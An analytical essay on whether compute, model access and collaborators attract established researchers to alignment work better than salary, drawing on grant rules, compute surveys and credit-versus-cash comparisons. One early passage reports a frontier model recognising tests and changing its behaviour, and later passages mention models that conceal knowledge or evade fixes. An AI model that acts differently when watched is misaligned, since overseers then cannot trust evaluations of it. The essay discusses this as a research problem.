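# Compute, Model Access and Collaborators as Inducements to Alignment Research

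## What is being offered, to whom, and what it is supposed to achieve

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who supervise them. Governments, charities and AI companies are trying to draw more scientists into it. Some offer money, and many also offer things that scientists need for the work and may struggle to get: computing power, access to the most advanced AI models, data, engineers' time, and colleagues who already know the field. These offers are based on the belief that better means for doing research will attract established researchers more readily than higher pay. Established researchers here are people with a research record and an agenda of their own, typically professors or senior scientists in industry.

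### Alignment research, frontier models and compute

Definitions of alignment vary a little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that current work focuses more on behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* for applicants to a research fund it leads. The guidance describes the practical work through two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

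Developers, for example, test a model for dangerous or deceptive behaviour before they release it, but some recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour accordingly. Casper and colleagues describe tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside testing group. The model's output included so many remarks about apparently being in a test that Apollo concluded its results could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. To study this problem, a scientist needs a model that shows the behaviour and enough computing time to run it repeatedly.

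A model here is a program that developers create by training it on data, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Outside researchers usually use frontier models over the internet, paying in advance for API credits. They see the models' answers but little of their internal workings. With open-weight models, anyone can download, inspect and modify the trained parameters. Casper and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders know little about how developers build and safeguard most advanced models, sometimes because companies are protecting trade secrets, and this makes independent study harder.

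Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Researchers usually measure it in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is the use of one specialised chip for one hour. A lab with four such chips running continuously has 35,040 GPU-hours a year. Companies use far more, and the amount keeps rising. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months, or grows about fivefold each year. It also reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from a university. The companies whose products alignment researchers want to study therefore often own the inputs that are hardest to get.

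### A professor's salary and a professor's grants

Helen Brandt is an invented American professor of computer science. She has two doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher and four GPUs, and she studies how to compress neural networks so that they run on cheaper machines. Her university pays her for nine months of the year. She is a full professor and earns the median nine-month salary for that rank in US computing departments, which was $203,943 in CRA's *Faculty Salaries*, part of a 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association. The median for an assistant professor, the starting rank, was $131,032.

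That salary does not pay for the lab. She funds the lab by writing proposals to outside funders, and her university receives and administers any money they award. A typical American grant budget covers wages for students and postdocs, equipment, travel, computing services, and overhead, which is the university's charge for buildings and administration. It also covers the professor's own time, so part of a grant can become her personal income.

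The rules keep that income small. Under *Chapter II*, the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) proposal instructions, a professor's regular salary already covers the research she does during term. As a general policy, all her NSF grants together may pay her for no more than two months a year, though NSF can approve more if the budget justifies it. According to a Caltech guide, NSF first wrote the limit for professors whose universities paid them for nine months and who had to raise the other three months' pay from research funds.

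Brandt's summer pay is $22,660 a month, so two months come to $45,321. Other funders might cover a third month, but universities set their own limits. SMU's *Compensation from Sponsored Research Project Funding*, the policy of a private university in Texas, limits summer pay to one third of the nine-month salary, which would be $67,981 for Brandt. A funder can't raise her monthly rate either. Central Washington University's *Compensation from Externally Sponsored Projects* cites a federal regulation for the rule that such pay should never exceed a person's normal rate. A grant can cover part of her term-time salary, which may free her from some teaching, but her income stays the same. If a funder doubles her grant from $500,000 to $1 million, she can hire more people and buy more computing, but the limit on her own pay stays the same.

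The British fund follows similar principles. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the money goes to the host organisation and covers salaries only for time staff spend directly on the project. It cannot be spent on gifts. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the grant can pay for doctoral students, postdocs and the professor's own time, and it comes with milestones and reporting requirements.

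Grants can also raise personal income more slowly, through promotion. Allen and Taufer, both professors, write from their own experience that universities often treat winning grants as a significant sign of research excellence. Promotion brings higher pay, and the two medians above differ by $72,911. An assistant professor who seeks research money is therefore partly seeking a higher future salary. That motive is mostly absent for someone in Brandt's position, which is one reason to expect senior and junior academics to respond differently to the same grant.

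### Salary, research cash and in-kind inputs

Someone who wants Brandt to work on alignment can offer her a higher salary, cash for her research, or in-kind inputs such as compute credits, access to a model, a dataset, an engineer's working days, or regular conversations with an expert. Only the salary is personal pay. The research cash goes to her university, and she directs it, within an agreed budget, to whatever the project needs. Contrasting "money" with "resources" tends to obscure this difference, because it groups a research grant with a raise.

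Many programmes offer more than one form of support. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that a package might combine cash, compute credits and help from expert researchers. Programmes that offer only access are also common, and most have no particular connection with alignment. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten that were open to academics in September 2026. Six granted credits, two granted seats (user accounts on a company's service), one allocated computing time and one offered a mixture.

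Inputs of this kind cost the giver money, though people sometimes call them non-monetary. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), serving customers, developing stronger models and doing safety research compete for an AI company's chips. The paper's reference case gives 45 percent of compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Credits for outside scientists draw on a similar stock of chips. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it valued the cloud credits from Amazon Web Services at up to £5 million.

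A figure like that may overstate what the giver gives up. Donating compute costs little more than the electricity if the chips would otherwise sit idle, but nearly the full price if a paying customer is waiting for them. The list price of the credits is therefore a poor guide to their cost, and a fair test of resources against pay would compare a package of inputs with a raise that costs the giver the same amount.

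The three offers are harder to separate for a senior scientist in industry, whose employer supplies the salary, computing and colleagues together. An outside funder's computing credits may add little to what the company already provides, so most of the argument about inducements concerns academics.

### Enabling, redirecting and recruiting

An offer can enable someone who wants to do alignment research but cannot. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, says in *Compute Cluster* that it provides free computing because many researchers outside industry are unable to pursue advanced safety work. As of April 2025, the service had 256 GPUs and a team to help users. Running continuously, those GPUs would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, 64 times as many as Brandt's four.

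Redirecting is a more ambitious aim, in which the offer changes the questions a researcher works on. The UK AI Security Institute also had this aim when it invited people from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". But funders may find it hard to distinguish redirection on an application form from relabelling, in which a researcher uses the funder's vocabulary to describe work she had already planned.

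Recruiting moves the researcher to a new employer. The web page for the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also advertises jobs at the institute, with "substantial funding and computing resources" and priority access to top models for staff. These inputs are much the same as those in a grant, but a job comes with a salary, a city and colleagues. When a professor accepts one, we can't tell from her move alone which part of the offer persuaded her.

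In every case, a funder should want to know the offer's additionality, which is the alignment work that would not have happened without it. If a professor could have got the same computing from her university, enabling her adds nothing. A recruit who already worked on alignment adds only what she does in the new post beyond what she would have done in the old one, minus whatever her former students no longer do. Redirection has the largest potential gain per person, since the person starts out doing no alignment work, but it also requires the strongest offer.

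### The claim in four premises

The belief that resources move established researchers into alignment more than pay does is really several beliefs. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Scarcity: the researcher lacks an input that alignment work needs.
2. Preference: she values that input above an equally costly rise in pay.
3. Direction: she changes her topic when the funder ties the input to alignment.
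4. Persistence: she keeps to the topic after the support ends.

Redirecting requires all four premises, while enabling does not require the third, because the researcher has already chosen the topic. No known study has followed the same group of researchers through the whole sequence. The evidence comes from different people in different fields, and support for each premise separately does not show that all four hold for the same person. If each premise held for 70 percent of professors, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 24 percent. The premises are probably not independent (a professor who is desperate for compute may well value it more and be more willing to change topics to get it). This could raise the figure considerably, but nobody has measured by how much.

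A foundation offers Brandt GPU time, API credits and one day a week of an engineer's work for two years, on condition that she switches to studying how to detect when a model conceals what it knows. The package costs the foundation $100,000 a year. The alternative is a raise of $100,000 a year, nearly half her nine-month salary, for the same change of topic. Grant rules make such a raise hard to deliver at her present university, so it would probably come with a new job, but this comparison ignores that for now.

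Compute isn't scarce for Brandt if the new project is small enough to run on her own four GPUs. She might still prefer the package to the raise, because her compression experiments can use any amount of compute. She might take up the new question to get the package, and work on it for the rest of her career. But a shortage of compute never kept her away from alignment. Perhaps nobody had asked her, and a workshop invitation costing a few thousand dollars would have had the same effect.

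Now suppose the project does need the extra computing, and Brandt has two children at college. She would change topic for the package and would not go back, but if she could choose, she would take the $100,000 instead. Economists call the pay that a person gives up or demands in exchange for better or worse working conditions a compensating wage differential. Brandt would give up some pay for a better-equipped lab, but not $100,000. The foundation's offer succeeds even though the claim that it beats an equally costly raise is false. Of the four premises, only preference can fail without harming the foundation's programme.

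The offer may not change the direction of Brandt's research. She may want the computing badly, more than the money, and still decline because she thinks compression matters more. Or she may accept, retitle her current project "efficient models for safe oversight", and carry on as before. The case for expecting a real change rests on academic career incentives. Allen and Taufer argue that where promotion depends on funding, faculty may reasonably "pursue what is fundable rather than what they consider most important". They offer this as a concern for the field to investigate, and a tenured full professor has less reason to follow funding than the junior colleagues they have in mind.

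The last thing that can fail is persistence. Brandt does two years of honest alignment work and publishes two papers. Then the credits run out, a large grant for efficient hardware comes up, and she returns to compression. The two years still had value, since the papers remain and one of her students may continue the work elsewhere, but the foundation had hoped she would stay in alignment research. Short funding periods make this a practical worry. The UK AI Security Institute recommended that projects in the Alignment Project generally last 6 to 24 months, and said that its money was not meant to cover a full four-year doctorate. A professor who puts a new student on an alignment question must find funding for the remaining years elsewhere, and may have to change subject to get it. Funders seldom publish figures that would show how often researchers leave alignment when their support ends.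 Of the ten access programmes that Lavinda examined, seven reported no measure of use or outcomes.

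## How short of compute academic researchers are

A professor who has enough compute for her current research may have far too little for the research a funder wants her to do. The scarcity premise is about the latter, but surveys have mostly covered academics' existing projects. In the largest of these surveys, lack of compute stopped fewer projects than lack of people or data did, although it often forced researchers to change their plans.

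### The Georgetown survey of 2022

The most detailed evidence comes from a June 2022 survey of AI researchers by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. CSET listed 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences from 2016 to 2021 while they had a US affiliation. To reach more people in industry, it added 3,894 workers in technical AI jobs, found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, a response rate of about 1.7% if everyone on the two lists was invited. Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

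So few replies could easily give a skewed picture. People who are frustrated about compute may be more likely to answer a survey about it, which would exaggerate the shortage. The sample could also understate the shortage, because the lists contained only people who had published in a leading venue or found an AI job. CSET collected 47 more responses through its networks and found that including them did not change the core results, but those people had also volunteered.

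The survey asked respondents what had mattered to the success of the project they considered their most significant contribution of the past five years. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. Respondents could rate every factor highly, so the survey also asked what they would spend the money on first if their current project's budget doubled. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

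Respondents reported that in the past two years they had rejected and abandoned projects significantly more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. While 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, 76% had revised one at least "sometimes" for that reason. Compute shortages therefore seem to change projects more often than they stop them.

Changing an experiment to fit the available compute matters more for some research questions than for others. A researcher who planned to test a training method on a model with 70 billion parameters may settle for one with 7 billion. For many purposes she loses little, but the smaller test won't show whether the method keeps working as models grow.

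Academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, although academics had paid less. But a GPU-hour provides more computation on some chips than on others. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists the RTX 3090, a popular desktop chip, at 70 trillion operations a second and the A100, a data-centre chip, at 310 trillion. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could have missed a difference of that kind. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had outgrown their access over the previous two years, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would hold back their work in the coming decade.

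The CSET survey was conducted five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the field has changed quickly since. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT, rose from 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Of the CSET respondents, 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. Developers have since kept increasing training compute rapidly. A repeat of the survey might well find more concern about compute, but no known survey has used the same questions since.

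### Four GPUs for a few days

In July 2021, Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 people who worked on natural language processing (NLP) for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). Of the 229 who gave a number of GPUs, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people each had more than 100, and together they accounted for 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey. The totals are rough because several users of one cluster may have counted the same GPUs, but the inequality is far too large for double counting to explain all of it.

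The largest differences were between individuals. Researchers at large companies tended to have more GPUs than professors, but the gap was not statistically significant, and a few extreme cases accounted for most of the imbalance. Over the previous year, 57% of all respondents had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects. This is compatible with the CSET finding that 43% had never rejected a project over compute, since a researcher can drop one experiment and still publish the paper.

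Khandelwal and colleagues asked similar questions of 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024, well after ChatGPT's release. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with access at 3 out of 5 or lower. Khandelwal and colleagues interpret this as dissatisfaction, but a 3 meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to", so the two thirds include people with fairly mild complaints as well as people who can hardly work.

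That survey is weak evidence about professors, because it spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and about 60% of respondents were doctoral students. It still shows how much circumstances vary. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster, while a respondent in Switzerland was looking forward to an initiative with 10,000 H100s, the faster successor to the A100, for the country's universities. Some respondents had to queue for GPUs, and one reported waits of up to two or three days.

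Published papers show the same typical number. Hao and colleagues found that the median accepted paper on foundation models used four GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, by Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), examined 13,921 papers from three NLP conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave enough detail, the median setup could do 1,248 trillion operations a second, about as much as four A100s. Only 11.7% of the papers that gave a GPU count reported nine or more. But papers can understate what a project used. Hao and colleagues could compare 140 papers with their first authors' accounts, and in 46% of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some of the extra GPUs probably ran experiments that were never published.

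*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, estimates that adapting or running an existing model typically takes four to eight H100s, and that few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks. Only 10% of the academics in the April 2024 survey had access to H100s. By that standard, the typical academic has perhaps a quarter to half of the compute they need, and a funder can supply the rest fairly cheaply.

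Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. CSET surveyed only people in the United States, and Lee and colleagues got no responses from Africa. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) describes a much more basic shortage, in which students without GPUs learn machine learning largely as formulas and staff say they cannot afford enough chips.

### The growing distance from industry

Academic labs produced about 65% of the most compute-intensive notable models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. These figures come from *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), which covers 650 notable models and counts those in the top quarter for training compute in their time. The paper also analyses about 1.2 million publications in 25 subfields from 2012 to 2021. When words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in a subfield's abstracts,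 the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. In language modelling it fell by 2.76%.

This could be because academics leave topics that become expensive, but the academic share also falls when companies publish more, or when professors who stay in a topic team up with a company to use its computers. Academics seem to have withdrawn mainly from training large models, and much less from studying them. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 papers on foundation models with a senior author in academia and 1,425 with one in industry. Most papers from both groups ran or adapted an existing model. Only 13% dealt with pre-training, the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge general dataset. Pre-training papers were also the only kind that used significantly more GPUs than others.

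Universities are adding computing power, but more slowly than companies. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the large shared computers at more than 50 institutions and estimated growth of about 18% a year for universities, 43% for national laboratories and 78% for industry. At those rates, university systems become 2.3 times as large in five years, and industrial ones 18 times as large. Campuses also differ greatly. Texas A&M is spending $45 million on a system with 760 GPUs, while Clemson's cluster has about 4% of the peak performance of Purdue's newest one. Professors share these machines with physicists and biologists, so even on a campus with a large system, a professor may get only four GPUs and have to wait for them.

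Most of the money for closing the gap goes to institutions that already have funding. Allen and Taufer report that the research spending needed to put a US computing department in the top tenth rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while spending near the bottom hardly changed. Shared national computers help, and a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on shared national systems. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer still relied on the April 2024 survey of 50 people to describe how much compute a typical academic has.

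### Why people without compute may report no shortage

In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), two of the CSET researchers said academics had expressed so little concern because those with little compute had already chosen and settled into subfields and projects that needed little of it. One survey respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that such areas held several lifetimes' worth of projects.

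Surveys can understate the shortage of compute, because researchers who lack it may stop proposing projects that need it. Suppose that 60 of 100 new professors would like to train large models, but 45 of the 60 cannot get the compute and choose other research. Ten years later, a survey asks all 100 whether they have recently rejected a project for lack of compute. The 45 answer no because they stopped considering such projects long ago, and only the 15 who stayed with large models answer yes. The survey therefore records a shortage among 15% of professors, although lack of compute changed the careers of 45%. Unemployment statistics have a similar gap, because they usually leave out people who have given up looking for work.

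The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Some academics who work with little compute never wanted more, and the surveys cannot distinguish them from people who gave up on getting it. CSET said in a preview that its survey had looked at how greater access would change researchers' choice of work. A funder would most like to see that result, but the paper by Gelles and colleagues reports no such result.

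Researchers who have settled into work that needs little computing power may also have done well there. Chen and colleagues compared computing power with citations for papers from 2020 to 2023. The fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90% of the reported computing power, but only 27 to 32% of the citations. After adjustment for other differences between papers, ten times the computing power went with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. This doesn't show what extra chips would do for any one project, since researchers choose their hardware to suit the question. But it suggests that an academic can build a good reputation on four GPUs, and may feel little need to leave a topic that suits them.

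The selection problem matters in two ways for an offer meant to redirect people. A professor who is content with her present topic might badly lack compute for a new one, so a low level of complaint does not mean that compute would have no effect. But compute alone is unlikely to tempt her, since she feels no shortage and first has to want to answer the new question. If she once wanted to work on large models and gave up, the offer may revive that ambition, but more GPUs would not replace the students, software and reputation she now has in another subject.

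The researchers who most want compute are those who already use a lot of it. In the CSET survey, worry about future access rose with current use, and academics near the top of the range of use were the most worried group. Heavy users also chose compute as their first budget priority more often. Gelles and colleagues suggest that these researchers had chosen fields or methods that consume a lot of compute. In such fields, bigger experiments are often better, and researchers compete with companies that have thousands of GPUs. Heavy users also have the software and experience to use new chips immediately. An offer of compute open to everyone may therefore go mainly to them, and Gelles and colleagues warn that this could widen existing divides.

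An alignment funder might welcome that result, since people who already handle large models have skills the field needs. But they can also use almost any amount of compute on their existing work, so they have the most to gain from relabelling it as alignment. Someone like Brandt, with four GPUs and a settled topic, has less reason to apply. If she did apply to work on an alignment question her own machines couldn't handle, the compute would be more likely to produce work that would not otherwise have happened.

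### Which alignment research needs large compute

Some alignment research needs almost no compute. A theorist trying to prove when a weak judge can reliably check a stronger system's answers needs time, colleagues and perhaps a laptop. Other researchers run experiments on small models. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies small networks whose workings people can translate into readable code. Its main set of experiments took 2,160 training runs and an estimated 260 to 415 GPU-hours. CPUs were the bottleneck for some of the checks on what a network had learned, and one attempt ran for more than eight hours without finishing.

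A larger group of projects adapts an existing open-weight model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, training it further on new data. It used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each run took 8 to 24 GPU-hours, but the whole project used much more compute. The experiments added after review took about 4,200 GPU-hours, including exploratory runs. *ThinkSafe* (2026), on making reasoning models refuse harmful requests, ran all its experiments on two H100s. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) used two or three H100s at a time, and the whole project used more compute than the runs it lists.

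Compute needs rise quickly in research on training data, because the researcher may have to train a new model for each version of the data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained 21 models from scratch to study how unsafe pictures in the training data affect an image generator. Its first round of experiments took about 3,400 GPU-hours, and a later round took about 2,900 on newer chips.

To measure what academic hardware can do, Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long four A100 GPUs would take to reproduce models from Pythia, a family of open-weight language models for research. The 1-billion-parameter model would take 18 days with well-chosen settings and 41 with default settings, so part of the apparent compute shortage is a lack of know-how. The 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 170 days even with good settings. The table below compares these figures with the alignment and safety studies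 above, for a lab with four GPUs.

| Work | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiments in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* | 260–415 | 3–4 days |
| Training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model once | 1,728 | 18 days |
| First round of *No Safe Dose* | 3,400 | 5 weeks |
| Later experiments in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* | 4,200 | 6 weeks |
| Training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model once | 16,320 | 24 weeks |
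| Training the same model ten times | 163,200 | 4.7 years |

The times hold only if every chip is as fast as the one used in the original work. Khandelwal and colleagues found the H100 roughly twice as fast as the A100, so the first round of *No Safe Dose*, which ran on H100s, would take more like eleven weeks on four A100s.

Suppose Brandt wants to know whether stories about deceptive AI in the training data make a language model more deceptive. She needs several models trained with the stories and several trained without them, because two training runs on the same data can turn out differently. Training ten models with 6.9 billion parameters each would take her four GPUs almost five years. The whole 256-GPU CAIS cluster could do it in less than four weeks at A100 speed. She could train ten 1-billion-parameter models on her own GPUs in six months if her students used the GPUs for nothing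 else.

Studying a finished model takes less computing time but a lot of memory. In the common 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes. Two 80-gigabyte A100s can barely hold it, but Brandt could run it comfortably on her four and examine its inner workings. Retraining all its parameters by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes in total, which would fill 14 A100s. A model with a trillion parameters would need 25 A100s just to load. Compression, Brandt's speciality, can reduce the memory by a factor of two to four, though she would then have to show that the compressed model still behaves like the original.

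How much compute alignment research needs therefore depends heavily on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. Small models let a researcher repeat an experiment hundreds of times and identify what caused the result. But some of the behaviour that most worries alignment researchers, such as recognising a test and acting differently during it, may be weak or absent in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A fix that works on such a model could fail on one that can detect and evade it. Studying this kind of behaviour takes more than four GPUs, so many academics would need outside help. The 2026 studies above cannot show how many research questions need that much compute, because experiments that nobody could afford to run aren't published.

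*Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* was an online poll that asked academic alignment groups and independent researchers about demand for a shared cluster outside the universities. The post announcing it said that groups spent many hours managing small servers and that university rules on hiring, pay and purchasing made this harder, but that some groups had large university clusters and might not need the service. No results of the poll are known. One reader replied that Google was already giving researchers a great deal of free time on its own AI chips, and that much of it went unused. According to this reader, people were passing up computing worth more than $50,000 a month because they could not pay for the cloud services needed to use it, which cost less than $500 a month.

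## Compute credits compared with cash grants

Compute credits of $100,000 are seldom worth exactly $100,000 in cash to the researcher who receives them. Their value relative to cash depends mainly on how much compute her lab would have bought anyway and how much of a cash grant her university would keep. In an extreme case, if the reader who described Google's unused chips was right, a lab that cannot pay a $500 cloud bill gets nothing out of $50,000 of free computing.

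### When credits are as good as cash

Suppose Brandt spends $20,000 of her research budget on cloud computing each year. She could use more, but if her budget grew she would hire another student first. A gift of $20,000 in credits is then worth as much to her as cash, provided her funders let her move money within the budget. She can run her planned experiments on the credits and put the $20,000 she saves towards a student.

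Suppose a researcher who planned to spend $20,000 on compute receives $100,000 in credits. Only the first $20,000 replaces money she would have spent. The other $80,000 pays for experiments she values less than hiring another student, so those extra credits are worth less than $80,000 to her. If nobody in her lab has time to run the experiments, the extra credits are worth nothing.

Credits can also be worth more than their cash value when they come with something the lab could not have bought for the same money. *Build on Trainium*, a programme from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives academics blocks of time on a cluster of up to 40,000 chips and contact with Amazon's experts, which few professors could buy with a grant. Credits are also often exempt from overhead.

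### The effect of overhead

A cash grant of $100,000 usually has to cover the university's overhead as well as the research. If overhead is 50% of direct costs (the costs of the project itself), Brandt can spend about $66,700 on research and the university keeps the other $33,300. Compute credits go into an account with the cloud company, so the university might not take any overhead from them.

Suppose Brandt is studying whether stories about deceptive AI make a model more deceptive, and wants to train as many models as she can. She would spend the whole grant on compute. The cash buys $66,700 of compute and the credits buy $100,000, so she prefers the credits.

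Suppose the professor would still rather hire a student. The first $20,000 of credits saves her $20,000. If she values the remaining $80,000 at 25 cents on the dollar, the credits are worth $40,000 to her in total, and she prefers the cash. She would prefer the credits only if she valued that remainder at more than about 58 cents on the dollar.

Overhead rules vary widely and can remove most of credits' advantage. Amazon makes its research awards as unrestricted gifts to the university, and according to the University at Albany's *Amazon Science*, applicants may not budget for indirect costs (overhead). Some universities charge a different fee on gifts. The University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards* (2026) tells faculty to include an "institutional gift assessment" within Amazon's maximum. If such a fee took 5% of a $100,000 gift, Brandt would have $95,000 to spend, and credits would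 have to be worth 95 cents on the dollar to match it. Many American universities also charge no overhead on large equipment, so a professor buying a GPU server may keep nearly all of a cash grant.

### Expiry dates, purchasing rules, queues and skills

Credits lose value if the lab cannot use them in time. AWS's general research programme cancels unused credits after one year and does not automatically extend them. Suppose Brandt's $100,000 in credits arrives in June, but the student who will use it starts in September and needs a month to move the lab's software, so the first four months are lost. If the student then spends about $8,300 a month, as Brandt had planned, a third of the credits will lapse, which is as much as Brandt would have lost to overhead on a cash grant.

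The account can also cost the lab money. AWS requires a valid credit card, excludes some of its services from the credits, and charges the card, without refunds, for any use after the credits run out or expire. A student who forgets to switch off a machine can therefore leave the lab with a bill. A professor whose university makes it difficult to pay for cloud services may turn down the credits for this reason. At other universities, purchasing rules favour credits, because a lab that receives free computing does not have to take a large purchase through the procurement office.

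A shared cluster is free to use, but researchers may have to wait for GPUs. CAIS limits jobs on its cluster to 48 hours unless its staff approve a longer run, and its scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. The 18-day training run for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model would need that approval, or Brandt could split it into nine jobs, each of which might have to wait. CAIS also warns that reserving GPUs may be impossible in the weeks before major conference deadlines, when many researchers need them most. A lab with a cash grant can try to rent GPUs elsewhere during those weeks.

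Researchers also need someone who knows how to use the machine. One respondent to the CSET survey said that compute was not standardised enough, and that moving to a new system would take "technical staff who can manage the transition and guide development". The managers of the US government's National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot have faced this problem. In June 2025 NSF gave PSC, the supercomputing centre in Pittsburgh, extra money so that each of the 30 NAIRR projects on one of its machines could have a staff member as a collaborator.

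The need for skill also affects who gets compute. In *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a set of slides for applicants, Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) list failure to demonstrate readiness for the proposed scale as a common mistake. They ask whether the team has experience at a similar scale, which is hard to get on four GPUs. Partly to help teams without that experience, NAIRR now offers start-up projects of up to three months, in which a lab can test its methods before requesting more compute.

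### What credits cost the giver

Credits priced at $100,000 may cost the giver much less than $100,000 in cash. Amazon's programme is built around Trainium, its own AI chip. Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon gives AI researchers free computing access to Trainium chips* reports that the 40,000 chips on offer were from the first generation, and that Amazon had already released a second. Fewer customers were probably willing to pay full price for the older chips.

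Suppose credits cost Amazon 30 cents on the dollar, so a $100,000 gift costs it $30,000. The Brandt who wants a student values that gift at $40,000. If Amazon gave her $30,000 in cash, 50% overhead would leave her $20,000. She would still choose $100,000 of cash over $100,000 of credits, but for the same cost to Amazon, credits are worth twice as much to her. The 30-cent figure is invented because Amazon does not publish the real one, but its offers are consistent with a low figure. According to Boston University's *Funding Opportunity*, a spring 2025 award could include up to $100,000 on average in cash, up to $250,000 in credits, or both.

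A charity that rents chips at the market price has no such advantage, so it needs another reason to give credits instead of cash, such as avoiding overhead or keeping the researcher on the chosen topic.

### What researchers asked the government for

In the CSET survey, Gelles and colleagues also asked researchers which of five kinds of government support they would find useful. Grants received 325 selections, compute 268, data 238, technical staff 148, and guidelines, standards and frameworks 124. These 1,103 selections came from at most 533 people, which means many respondents chose more than one.

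Gelles and colleagues suggest that flexibility explains the order. Researchers can spend a grant on almost anything and can use compute for any calculation, but outside technical staff might not be people they would have chosen. Several respondents wrote that they would prefer grants. One argued that governments are bad at predicting what researchers will need, so it is "better to give funding and let the users themselves determine what they need". Five doubted that government compute would stay accessible, well supported and up to date. Another wanted the government to invest in people for 30 or 40 years instead of in hardware that lasts three to five years.

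At least half of the respondents would find compute useful, but only about a fifth would have bought it first if their project's budget had doubled. Evidently, many people would accept free compute even though it would not be their first purchase, and in that situation credits are worth less to them than their price.

The ranking supports only the conclusion that researchers somewhat prefer resources they can allocate to resources that a funder has already chosen. It doesn't measure how much less they value compute than grants, because respondents did not have to choose between a grant and compute of equal value, and someone who badly needed GPUs counted the same as someone who thought they might be useful. It also doesn't show that researchers want money for themselves, because the grants would pay for research.

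### Whether credits steer research better than cash

A funder who wants more alignment research may see the lack of flexibility as an advantage. If Brandt uses an alignment grant to pay a student, the student can spend half of each week on compression without the funder finding out. Compute is easier to police. CAIS allows only projects that it has approved in advance and suspends people who use the cluster for anything else. It excludes work that makes models more capable in general, even if the work also makes them safer. Project leaders must report on their research in February, June and October, and extensions depend partly on what they have produced.

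This makes direct diversion difficult, but Brandt can still divert her own resources. Suppose she had planned to run a small alignment project on her four GPUs. If she moves it to the CAIS cluster, her own machines are free for compression. She has followed every rule, but the gift has only increased her compression research. The credits are worth their full price to her because they replace compute she would have used anyway, which is also why they do not increase her alignment research.

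Credits influence the topic more when they go beyond what the lab would have provided for itself. Brandt can't do a training run that needs 64 GPUs on her own machines, and if the project would not have happened without the cluster, all of it is due to the gift. But she may value such a gift well below its price. A funder who only wanted to help her would therefore give cash, while one who cares about the topic could reasonably accept some loss of value in return for more control over it, provided she still finds the offer worth taking.

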